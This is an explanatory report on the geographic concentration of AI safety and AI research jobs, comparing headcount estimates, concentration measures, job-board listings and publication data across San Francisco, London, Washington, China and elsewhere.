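# The geographic concentration of AI safety and AI research jobs, and who gets to do them

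## What counts as an AI safety job, and how is geographic concentration measured?

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. These harms range from misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, to a loss of human control over systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. Most people paid to do this work live near a few cities, chiefly San Francisco and London, with much of the policy work in Washington. How concentrated the jobs appear depends on which ones count as AI safety jobs and how "concentrated" is defined.

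### The work and its employers

Technical staff study and modify AI models. Some work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model's neural network. Others run evaluations ("evals"), which test whether a model can do dangerous things or would behave badly if it had the chance. Alignment researchers look for training methods that make a model do what its developers intend, and AI control researchers design safeguards meant to work even if alignment fails. Non-technical staff draft policy and standards, advise officials, forecast AI progress and campaign.

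AI safety also includes field-building, which brings people into the field and supports them once they arrive. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, lists workshops, competitions, social events, fellowships and online resources in its *Field Building Projects*.

Several kinds of organization employ people to work on AI safety. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have safety teams within much larger workforces. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some nonprofits, such as METR, evaluate AI models, and others work on policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy nonprofit, answers requests for advice from AI companies and government bodies. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it also trained 74 people that year in a three-month fellowship, with cohorts in Washington and London. Universities host research groups, which are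 usually small. Governments have set up bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, and a few start-ups sell safety tools. Funders pay for much of the nonprofit work and employ some specialists themselves. The best known is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

An AI safety job is a paid job whose main task is AI safety, whoever the employer is. Many jobs at AI labs fall outside that definition. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed the labs' open roles and found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and 28% of OpenAI's. The locations of a lab's vacancies are therefore a poor guide to where safety work is done, even for a company that describes safety as its purpose.

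### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the usual figure for the size of the AI safety field, about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count part-time workers as fractions of one full-time worker. About 600 of these were technical and 500 non-technical. McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), was 300 technical and 100 non-technical, so by these counts the field nearly tripled in three years.

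McAleese looked for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. At non-technical organisations, often only some of the staff work on AI safety, so McAleese guessed the fraction. The resulting lists contain 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time-equivalent staff and 49 non-technical ones with 500. The UK AI Security Institute has 75 people across the two lists and Anthropic has 40, while dozens of organisations have five or fewer.

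Readers objected that this counts only people at organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed. It omits academics who split their week between alignment and ordinary language-model research and call themselves "language-model researchers", as well as researchers who work only on safety in departments that do not use the label. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which is listed with 10 FTEs, put the true number there at about 18. The same reader pointed to missing Chinese groups, including some that do call themselves AI safety groups. These gaps probably distort the geographic distribution as well as the total, since a web search for AI safety organisations will find groups in Berkeley more readily than groups in Beijing.

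There is also overcounting. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25 FTEs, but one of its own staff thought maybe a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. In the discussion of the 2022 count, a contributor had suggested 5 FTEs for the same centre. Some of the growth in non-technical work may therefore reflect a change in who is counted.

McAleese's count of lab safety staff looks low, at 105 people across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). According to a second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she put the number at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three labs and xAI, with roughly 200 at OpenAI. Six months of hiring can hardly explain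 a gap that size. McAleese and Olson more likely defined "safety" differently, and Mentat complains that Olson leaves the term undefined. Using her number for the labs would bring the field to nearly 1,400 people and put a larger share of them where the labs are.

In spring 2026, a contractor was working on a newer count for MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), which the contractor published, leaves out the totals, which MATS was to release in a formal report, but explains why counting is hard. One person held senior positions at four organisations and could easily have been counted four times, while the contractor was not counted at all despite spending weeks on work for the field. Another organisation trains young people for several causes and devotes perhaps 10–25% of its effort to AI. Until MATS's totals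 are available, McAleese's 1,100, as of September 2025, is the best-documented figure, though it is probably too low.

### Four measures of concentration

Suppose a field has exactly 100 jobs, spread over five invented cities that together have a million jobs of all kinds.

| City | Jobs in the field | All jobs | Location quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 200,000 | 2.0 |
| B | 25 | 250,000 | 1.0 |
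| C | 15 | 300,000 | 0.5 |
| D | 12 | 240,000 | 0.5 |
| E | 8 | 10,000 | 8.0 |

The *concentration ratio* is the share of jobs in the few largest places. Here the top two cities have 65% of the jobs and the top four have 92%. The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on how many places are counted and ignores how the jobs are divided among them. For example, the top-two ratio would still be 65% if A had 33 jobs and B had 32.

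A related measure is *the smallest number of cities that together hold half the jobs*. It is found by adding up jobs city by city, starting with the largest, until the total reaches 50. City A has only 40, but A and B together have more than 50, so the answer is two. This measure changes only in whole steps. If ten jobs moved from B to A, the answer would drop to one, even though 90% of the jobs had stayed in place.

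The *Herfindahl index* uses every city. One squares each city's share and adds the squares:

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.2658

The index would be 1 if a single city had every job and 0.2 if all five had equal numbers. Its inverse, 1 ÷ 0.2658 ≈ 3.8, means the field is as concentrated as one spread evenly over 3.8 cities. Squaring the shares gives larger cities more weight, and A alone contributes 60% of the total. Competition lawyers use the same index for firms in a market, normally with shares in percentage points, so 0.2658 becomes 2,658 out of a maximum of 10,000. Both scales are in use, according to ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024). For comparison, the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market split 30, 30, 20 and 20% among four firms, which scores 2,600.

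The *location quotient* measures whether a city has more of the field than expected for its size. It is the city's share of the field's jobs divided by its share of all jobs. City A has 40% of the field and 20% of all jobs, so its quotient is 2. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *QCEW Location Quotient Details* instead divides the field's share of local employment by its share of national employment, which is algebraically the same. In the bureau's example, private financial employment in Manhattan had a quotient of 2.99 in March 2026.

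City E has the highest quotient in the table but only eight jobs, and the same thing happens with real data. GlobeSt's *These Mid-Sized Cities Are Emerging as AI Strongholds* (2026) reports that Lake Charles, Louisiana, had AI vacancies at more than 14 times the national rate. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, had a little over six times the national rate, but more than 14,000 new postings. A quotient is therefore useful only alongside the number of jobs, which is surely the better guide for someone deciding where to look for work.

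None of the four measures counts the employers in a city, which matters a great deal to workers. Here, a hub is a metropolitan area where a person can change jobs without moving. If one laboratory had all 25 jobs in City B, the city would not be a hub, whatever its share. The Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026) found this kind of dependence in the south-eastern United States, where a few employers account for a larger share of AI hiring in smaller markets than in large ones.

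### Why counts disagree

Definitions cause the largest differences between estimates. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimated that the United States had 519,000 workers who build AI systems. An older, broader definition from their institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would have put the number at nearly 28 million. The definition can also change how geographically concentrated the jobs appear. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Donaldson, 2026), a British government study of vacancies from 2023, found that 60% of the most technical AI posts were in London and the South East, compared with 53% of all jobs that required some use of AI. If this pattern holds generally, a small, specialised field like AI safety should look more concentrated than AI work as a whole, even without any cause specific to safety.

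Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts vacancies, workers, organisations or papers. Vacancies show who is currently hiring, so they overstate places that are growing fast or losing staff quickly. They also miss posts filled by headhunting or word of mouth. Donaldson acknowledges this bias, which is probably worse in a field of about a thousand people, many of whom know one another. Counts of workers avoid these problems but usually rest on online profiles or guesswork, and Rathinam and Kinoshita derived even their worker estimate partly from vacancies. A count of organisations gives a one-person project the same weight as a government institute and tends to place everyone at headquarters. McAleese's published tables have no location column, so anyone mapping them has to add the cities. Papers can be traced to their authors' institutions, but counting them underrepresents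 policy advice and field-building, which produce few papers.

These measures also depend on where a city's boundaries are drawn. Suppose A and D are at opposite ends of a bay that commuters cross daily. Treated as one metropolitan area, they have 52 jobs. Without anyone moving, the number of places needed to hold half the field falls from two to one, the Herfindahl index rises from 0.27 to 0.36, and the location quotient is 1.2 for the combined area, compared with 2 for A alone. The San Francisco Bay Area poses this problem because American statistics often treat San Francisco and San Jose as separate metropolitan areas. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention…* (2023) reported that six metropolitan areas, including both of these, had nearly half of the vacancies in generative AI. If the bay had been counted as one area, the number would have been five.

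Measured concentration also depends on whether researchers are counted by where they work or where they come from. In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It found that 34% worked in the United States and 41% in China. The study treats the country of a researcher's first degree as their origin, and by that measure 13% came from the United States and 57% from China. Both pairs of figures are correct, so a writer could choose between them to emphasize American strength or American dependence on foreigners. Country of birth would give a third set of figures, since some students go abroad for their first degree.

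Finally, a single vacancy may list several cities. Suppose ten of City A's 40 jobs could also be filled in City B. Counting each vacancy once for every city it lists gives 110 entries, with 36% in A and 32% in B. Splitting the ten evenly gives 35% and 30%, and counting only the first city listed, here A, gives the original 40% and 25%. Remote jobs are harder to count because they may not list a city at all. In Donaldson's data, 28% of AI vacancies from 2021 to 2023 were remote or open to applicants anywhere in the UK, and the regional percentages exclude them.

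## How concentrated are AI and machine-learning jobs in general?

AI safety is a tiny part of a much larger AI labour market, which also clusters in a few places. The most recent count for North America is from the commercial property firm CBRE. Its *Rapid Growth of AI-Related Jobs Strengthens Top North American Markets* (2026) counts 751,000 tech workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada in June 2026, up 45% in a year. The San Francisco Bay Area had nearly 99,000 of them, New York 68,000, Seattle 42,000 and Washington DC 34,000. These four metropolitan areas had 37% of the US total.

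CBRE makes money from office leasing, so it has a commercial interest in growing tech cities. It counts LinkedIn members in tech occupations who list AI or machine-learning skills, so a programmer who adds "machine learning" to a profile joins the count without changing jobs. CBRE acknowledged in a footnote to the previous edition, *Scoring Tech Talent 2025* (2025), that the year's gains were newly acquired skills, not new jobs. In its 2026 press release, it nevertheless calls all of these people "AI jobs".

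Relative to employment in general, AI work is more concentrated in the United States than in Canada. The same release describes Canada as even more concentrated than the United States, because Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver have 60% of its AI-skilled workers. But Canada has fewer large cities, and those three have a large share of every kind of job. In the 2025 edition's data, they had 62% of the country's AI-skilled workers and about 36% of all its jobs, which gives a location quotient of 1.7. The Bay Area, New York and Seattle had 35% of America's AI-skilled workers but only about 10% of its jobs, which gives a quotient of 3.6.

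### New York's lead in tech and the Bay Area's lead in AI

In 2025 New York overtook the Bay Area as the largest market for tech workers of all kinds, with 394,300 workers to the Bay Area's 375,730. According to CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026), New York gained 30,640 tech workers between 2022 and 2025, while the Bay Area lost 23,900. The previous edition put the Bay Area at 405,330 in 2024, so unless CBRE has since revised that figure, the whole loss came in a single year.

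Tech companies employ 61% of the Bay Area's tech workers, while New York's are spread across finance and other industries (Estrada, 2026, *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years, surpassing San Francisco*). Since 2022, American employers in finance, insurance and real estate have added 90,530 tech jobs, while the tech industry has cut 21,262. This shift favored New York, where many programmers work for banks.

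Bay Area employers advertised a third more AI roles in mid-2026 than in mid-2022, but 73% fewer other tech roles. According to CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), 26% of the Bay Area's tech workers have AI skills, compared with 17% of New York's. (Estrada gives these figures as shares of job postings, but they are shares of workers.) New York could therefore pass the Bay Area in total tech workers and still have 31,000 fewer with AI skills.

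### The Bay Area's share depends on the denominator

CBRE's figures imply that the Bay Area has about 15% of America's AI-skilled workers, slightly less than the one-sixth CBRE states. The four leading metropolitan areas together have 241,754 such workers, and if these are 37% of the national total, that total is about 653,000.

Job advertisements produce different estimates. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) put the Bay Area's share of all AI-related postings at 13%. In 2023, Brookings looked only at generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, and found nearly a quarter of the postings in the Bay Area and over 60% in ten metropolitan areas. The two studies cover different jobs, so the figures do not show that the Bay Area's share fell. Generative AI was a new specialism in 2023, and much of the work was building the models. "AI-related" covers a far wider range of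 jobs, including maintaining fraud-detection systems at banks.

Brookings' *The geography of AI* (2021) found that the Bay Area and 13 "early adopter" metropolitan areas had over half of the country's AI activity. The report counted a mixture of federal contracts, conference papers, patents, start-ups, job postings and job profiles as activity, so the result cannot be compared with a share of jobs alone.

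These shares don't adjust for the Bay Area's size, but CBRE's 2025 edition has the figures needed to calculate a location quotient, which does. The Bay Area's 405,330 tech workers were 11.4% of everyone employed there, which implies about 3.56 million jobs. The country's 6.16 million tech workers were 4.0% of its workforce, which implies about 154 million jobs. The Bay Area therefore had 2.3% of American jobs. RENTV's *Seattle-Area Ranks Second Among Top Tech Talent Market Amid Adoption of AI* (2025), which reprints CBRE material, gives the region 76,079 AI-skilled workers that year, or 17.0% of the US total. Dividing 17.0 by 2.3 gives a location quotient of about 7.4.

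| Metropolitan area | Share of US AI-skilled workers, mid-2025 | Share of all US jobs, 2024 | Location quotient, AI-skilled workers | Location quotient, all tech workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 17.0% | 2.3% | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Seattle | 7.4% | 1.4% | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| New York | 10.6% | 6.1% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

These quotients come from unrounded shares, but CBRE rounds the percentages it publishes, so the Bay Area's true value could be anywhere from about 7.1 to 7.6. The dates of the data also differ by some months. Neither problem affects the pattern. New York has more AI-skilled workers than Seattle mainly because it is so large, and its share of tech workers in general is almost exactly what its size would predict. AI skills are two and a half times as over-represented in the Bay Area as tech work is, which fits the expectation that a narrower specialism will look more concentrated.

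### Comparison with other occupations

The most direct comparison with other lines of work comes from *AI jobs crowd. Care jobs spread* (2026), by MobiusEngine Jobs, a company that sells job-search services. The company took the vacancies listed on American employers' own websites on 29 October 2026 and found, for each occupation, the smallest number of cities that together had half the vacancies.

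| Occupation | Cities with half of US vacancies |
|---|---|
| Quantitative finance and investment banking | 3 |
| AI and machine learning | 16 |
| Data scientist | 20 |
| Product manager | 20 |
| Software engineer | 26 |
| Teacher | 196 |
| Pharmacy | 251 |
| Registered nurse | 277 |
| Skilled trades | 386 |
| Driver | 481 |
| Store and restaurant staff | 522 |

Software engineering is a fairer comparison for AI than nursing, where the contrast is striking but arises because nurses have to work where patients live. The gap between AI and software engineering is modest, at 16 cities against 26. Finance is far more concentrated than either AI or software engineering.

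The number of vacancies alone doesn't explain why AI jobs are concentrated in fewer cities than nursing jobs. The sample had 8,040 vacancies in AI and 46,577 in nursing, but pharmacy had fewer than AI and its count was still 251 cities. The company repeated the exercise with postings from LinkedIn and the large job boards between March and August and got 17 cities for AI and 197 for nursing. The nursing figure therefore depends a good deal on the source, while the AI figure barely changes.

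The ranking of individual cities calls for more caution. New York comes first with 12.1% of AI vacancies and San Francisco second with 8.4%, but the company counts cities, not metropolitan areas, so San Francisco's share excludes San Jose and the rest of Silicon Valley. The company counts a job title once per employer and city, however many people the employer wants to hire, which probably understates the share of places with a few very large recruiters. It identifies AI vacancies by words in the title, so it could miss a lab's advertisement for a plain "research scientist". It also left out the 35% of AI vacancies that named no US city.

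### Is concentration rising or falling?

According to CBRE, the leading metropolitan areas had 44% of American AI-skilled workers in 2024, 35% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. The 2026 figure is higher than the 2025 one only because CBRE added Washington to the three areas it had counted before. The 2024 shares below use the counts in CBRE's *Demand for Specialized Tech Talent in Artificial Intelligence Surges Across North America* (2024). For the later years, the national total has to be worked out from CBRE's percentages.

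| Share of US AI-skilled workers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.6% | 17.0% | 15.1% |
| Seattle | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| New York | 9.7% | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| All three | 44% | 35% | 32% |

The four metropolitan areas in the 2026 headline had a 48% share two years earlier, so the share fell whichever set one follows. In those two years the Bay Area's count rose by 60% and Seattle's by 18%, while the national count more than doubled and those of Atlanta and Dallas more than tripled. In Canada, by contrast, the three leading cities' share hardly changed.

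The spread probably came from ordinary employers using AI. According to CBRE, tech companies employed 65% of the Bay Area's AI-skilled workers and 71% of Seattle's in 2024. By 2026 those shares had fallen to 52% and 58%. If a bank in Dallas trains its existing programmers to use machine learning, measured concentration falls even though no AI developer has left San Francisco. Some of the change may also come from people in every city adding AI to their profiles because it is fashionable. The LinkedIn figures cannot separate these explanations.

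The Bay Area's share of AI job postings, by contrast, seems to have risen and then fallen back, with little net change over four years. In June 2025, AI postings nationwide were 26% below their early-2022 peak, while the Bay Area's were at a record high, so its share must have been at least a third larger than at the national peak. A year later, both the Bay Area and the country had about a third more AI postings than in mid-2022, which implies that the Bay Area's share was back to roughly its mid-2022 level.

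In 2023 Brookings warned that generative AI was following earlier digital industries into the same few hubs. By 2025 it thought AI activity was "beginning to spread", though it called the spread modest. Of the 195 metropolitan areas it assessed, only San Francisco and San Jose were in its top tier, strong in talent, innovation and adoption, while 43 lagged in several of these. On balance, the evidence suggests that AI skills are spreading among employers generally. There is much less reason to think that the development of advanced models, the part of the industry closest to AI safety, is dispersing.

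### Where leading researchers work and where they trained

Worldwide figures for AI employment that use a common definition are hard to find, so most international comparisons use authors at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. The longest series began with MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. Its Global AI Talent Tracker sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of these, 59% worked at American institutions, 11% at Chinese ones and 10% at European ones (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). Only 20% had taken their first degree in the United States, while 29% had taken theirs in China, so America's lead depended heavily on people who had taken their first degree elsewhere.

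The United States no longer leads in where researchers work. In the Carnegie Endowment's count, which continues MacroPolo's series, China led by 41% to 34% in 2025, whereas the United States had led by 46% to 27% in 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang, also at Carnegie, give 42% for the United States and 28% for China in 2022, so the exact size of each change is uncertain. The 2025 edition also used AI tools to cover a far larger sample than MacroPolo's. Still, sampling error on the 2019 figure for the United States is only about four percentage points either way, far too little to explain the fall from 59% in 2019 to 34% in 2025.

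Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had taken their first degree in China and were working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. The group is small, but the result suggests that most of the change came from younger researchers who never left China, rather than from Chinese researchers leaving America. This fits Carnegie's finding that 69% of authors with a first degree from China worked there in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Carnegie attributes the rise to a booming Chinese AI industry and tighter American visa rules.

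The United States still gains researchers from migration. In Carnegie's 2025 sample, it had 2,145 more researchers than it had trained at undergraduate level, while China had 1,729 fewer. There were 30 Chinese-trained authors working in the United States for every American-trained author working in China, down from 46 in 2022. The United States also kept 89% of the researchers who took their first degree there, compared with 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe.

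Other counts of the 2025 conference also put China ahead of the United States, but their numbers differ. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing an analysis in *The Economist*, puts about 37% of the researchers in China and says that half began their careers there. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authors in China and 9,058 in the United States, a somewhat wider gap than Carnegie's. Some of the disagreement could come from how the counts treat Hong Kong and people with two employers. At another leading AI conference in 2026, mainland China had more than half of the papers only when combined with Hong Kong, which had 7.7%, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). The United States had about 32%.

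The numbers drop steeply after those two countries. Paper Copilot lists 1,120 authors in South Korea and 1,044 in the United Kingdom, which has less than 4% of the total despite having one of the main centres of AI safety. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of concentration within countries. It analysed the institutions behind every accepted paper and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs that increasingly shape AI research.

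### Papers and frontier models

China leads in AI publications overall, not only at elite conferences. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used OpenAlex, a large database of scholarly work, and divided the credit for each co-authored paper among the countries involved. China's share of AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to less than 25%. China has recently also had the largest share of highly cited papers, though Hung warns that citations measure influence and cannot establish quality.

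Judged by papers, the centre of AI research would therefore be China, but the frontier labs are still centred on San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, with Google DeepMind in London. Carnegie describes a recurring pattern in which an American lab releases a leading model and a Chinese model with downloadable weights soon comes close to matching it. This American lead largely doesn't show up in paper counts. Google ranked first among institutions in Carnegie's 2022 ranking but had lost that place to Peking University by 2025, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the eight institutions with the most NeurIPS authors in Paper Copilot's list. Companies that compete on their models have good reason to keep their best methods secret, so publication counts can understate the importance of the places where the most capable systems are built.

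## How concentrated are AI safety jobs?

AI safety jobs are far more concentrated than AI jobs in general. About half of the employers on one widely used list have jobs on the US West Coast, and nearly four in five have jobs in the United States or the United Kingdom. Safety papers come from many more places, including China, whose researchers barely appear on Western job lists.

### Employers by region

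80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, publishes a list of organisations it recommends to people who want to work on global problems. In November 2026 the list had 47 entries tagged "AI safety & policy". All but one also had region tags, which show roughly where the field is located.

| Region tag | Entries | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| US West Coast | 23 | 49% |
| Remote, global | 17 | 36% |
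| US East Coast | 16 | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 23% |
| Europe outside the UK | 7 | 15% |
| Asia, Africa or Latin America | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many entries have several tags. For example, the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, has a tag for each American coast and one for the UK. If each entry counts once, 30 of the 47 (64%) have an American tag and 37 (79%) have an American or British one. Of the other ten, four are purely remote, five have a European tag, and the youth campaign group Encode has no region.

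Some of the tags are wrong. ERA runs its fellowship in Cambridge, England, but is tagged as being in Europe outside the UK. The Institute for Law & AI is tagged as purely remote, but in February 2026 it was looking for an office manager in Cambridge. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, is tagged for the UK and the West Coast, but it was also hiring a national security specialist in Washington. All three corrections would add to the British and American totals. Two of the 47 entries are collections of vacancies and fellowships rather than employers. The "West Coast" tag also covers places outside the Bay Area, such as Los Angeles, where AE Studio hires.

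The list's omissions, however, probably make it exaggerate how few places have any AI safety work. 80,000 Hours chooses the organisations itself and knows the English-speaking nonprofit world best, so the list shows where the employers best known to this community are. It omits LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that was advertising two posts in March 2026, and the universities of Bonn and Stuttgart, which were both advertising AI safety research posts that month.

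The numbers of open roles partly correct for differences in the employers' size. Twenty-five of the 47 entries had open roles, 274 in all.

| Employer or collection | Open roles |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39 |
| Google DeepMind | 28 |
| OpenAI | 28 |
| US policy fellowships | 26 |
| FAR AI | 17 |
| Constellation | 15 |
| US Government | 15 |
| UK Government | 14 |
| Apollo Research | 11 |

The three labs' figures cover only safety, policy and security roles, and together make up 35% of the total. The government figures include some work on biological and nuclear risks. Entries tagged only West Coast had 94 of the 274 roles (34%), and those tagged only UK had 49 (18%). Both figures are rough because the page showed no number for 17 entries, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR.

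Individual vacancies show the distribution across cities more clearly than tags do. An older count of the 80,000 Hours job board, which covers the whole world, found 112 open roles in AI safety and policy, though the exact date of the count is uncertain. San Francisco had 61 of them (54%), London had 16 (14%), and the other 35 were elsewhere or remote. The two cities' shares give a Herfindahl index of at least 0.317, so the roles were at least as concentrated as a field spread evenly over about three cities. In MobiusEngine Jobs' count of all American AI vacancies, it took 16 cities to reach half of the total. The comparison is a little unfair because the 80,000 Hours board treats the Bay Area as one place and MobiusEngine splits it up, but even if a few Californian cities were merged, it would still take more than one place to reach half of MobiusEngine's total.

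### A few employers post many of the jobs

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the same job board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. At least 645 (18%) were at AI labs, including 253 at Anthropic, and 229 were at universities. Public institutions had 386, including 215 at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the other public-sector postings were in the United States or Britain, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the European Union.

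Anthropic and the UK institute account for about one posting in eight. Because the field has so few large recruiters, its geography depends heavily on where a handful of organisations put their offices. If the British government had put its institute in Manchester, London's share would be considerably lower.

The breakdown sorts fewer than half of the postings by type of employer, leaving out many small companies and some nonprofits. It counts 440 postings at 53 nonprofits, fewer than at the labs, whereas 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that nonprofit jobs were the most common kind for most of 2023 and 2024. Many of the unsorted postings presumably came from small nonprofits. 80,000 Hours adds that it may find nonprofit jobs more easily than jobs in sectors it knows less well, because it is a nonprofit that works closely with other nonprofits.

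Nearly half of the postings in the labs' total asked for information security skills, and only 37% asked for research skills. Someone who protects a model's weights from theft may well reduce the risk of catastrophe, but McAleese's count of the field would probably not include them.

Job postings are an imperfect measure of jobs. An employer may advertise one job twice or hire three people through a single advertisement. A recruitment drive can also distort counts over a short period. In two weeks of early 2026, for example, the Center for AI Safety advertised seven jobs, all in San Francisco and mostly in communications and operations.

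### Which lab offices hire for safety research

The labs have offices in many cities, but an office in a city is weak evidence that a lab does safety research there. In February and March 2026, OpenAI advertised three research posts in San Francisco, covering biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity risks, and automated red-teaming, which uses software to search for a model's weaknesses. Anthropic advertised for a research engineer to work on safeguards, also in San Francisco. Google DeepMind advertised a research post in London on the period after artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities).

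Anthropic was more flexible about location for other kinds of work. Its policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives and the head of its corporate security engineering team could work in San Francisco or New York, and its national security policy lead could work in San Francisco or Washington. On this evidence, Anthropic's East Coast offices do policy and security work, while its safety research stays in California.

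OpenAI has some safety work outside San Francisco. Its listing *Data Scientist, Safety* advertises a Trust & Safety post in London, and it has sought data scientists under the same title in San Francisco and New York. Their teams deal with misuse and misalignment, but also with fraud and the protection of vulnerable users. Whether such a post counts as an AI safety job depends on which of these problems the person mostly works on.

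None of these advertisements is for safety research at the labs' offices outside the United States and Britain, but they cover only a few weeks, so some may be done there. Sales makes up a large part of the labs' hiring and most obviously needs staff near the customer. A lab that opens an office in a new country is therefore more likely, at least at first, to hire salespeople and policy staff there than alignment researchers.

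### Where safety papers come from

AI safety publications are distributed very differently from jobs. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts English-language articles on AI safety by the countries of their authors' institutions. American institutions contributed to 11,829 articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total. China had 12%, Germany 5%, and the United Kingdom and India 4% each. Among the most-cited 10% of articles in each year, the American share was higher, at 30%, with China at 16% and the UK at 6%.

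ETO's own pages also give the United States 40% (*The state of global AI safety research*) and 30% (*Still a drop in the bucket*). Both pages describe earlier editions of the same data.

| Years covered | All articles | US share | US articles | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

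The American count fell by about 1,700, from 13,500, while the total nearly doubled. Some of the increase in the total reflects real growth elsewhere. From 2019 to 2024, annual output rose by 66% in the United States, by 365% in China and nearly sixteenfold in India. But the American count should have risen too, because the latest edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, when American authors published far more. Its fall suggests that the underlying data changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the new edition uses revised records of authors' affiliations and a revised classification of research fields.

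Another problem is that the world total includes articles with no recorded affiliation, which may not count for any country, according to ETO's *Documentation*. The ten most productive countries add up to only 56% of articles, even though an article with authors in two countries counts once for each. The other 44% come from smaller producers or have no recorded country. If none of that 44% had a recorded country, the United States would have at least 37% of the articles with one. The 21% is therefore best read as a minimum, and the fall from 40% does not show that the American share halved in two years.

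Missing data distorts the ratio of American to Chinese articles less, provided the gaps affect both countries about equally. The ratio fell from 3.3 to 1.7 over the three editions, so the American lead probably shrank, though the revisions make it hard to say by how much.

The United States still specialises in safety. In the 2017–2022 data, American authors contributed to 40% of safety articles but, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, only 18% of all AI articles. For China the figures were 12% and 25%. In the newest edition the contrast is smaller, at least against the two fields ETO highlights. The United States has 21% of articles on both safety and AI in medicine, and 18% of those on autonomous systems. China has 15% of the articles on AI in medicine and 19% of those on autonomous systems. ETO surely understates China's share in all of these fields, because Chinese authors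 often publish in Chinese and ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract.

ETO also defines AI safety very broadly, including algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, the German car-parts maker, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A narrower definition might well favour the United States more.

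Safety articles are also spread across many institutions. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both in Beijing. The top ten institutions together have less than 8% of the articles. These ten institutions are in seven metropolitan areas, which do not include London.

### Most conference papers come from outside the safety organisations

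Conference papers are a narrower test. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three of the main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. It classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The number rose from nine in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%.

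*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers a wider set of venues and finds a similar rise, from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 6.1% in 2025 in the three-conference count. Because two separate classifications agree this closely, the growth is less likely to be an artefact of how one model classified papers, though both had to separate safety from neighbouring topics such as fairness, and the boundary is unclear.

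In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (about 16%) showed a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder in their affiliations or acknowledgments, compared with five of nine in 2019. The safety organisations have published more each year, but output from researchers outside them has grown much faster.

The search missed roughly a tenth of the links to safety organisations, but including them would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. A more serious limitation is that a paper without a link may still come from the Bay Area. For example, a Berkeley professor who works on adversarial robustness with university money counts as outside the safety organisations, even though several are nearby. The result is about institutions, and it bears on geography only because universities are more widely spread than safety organisations.

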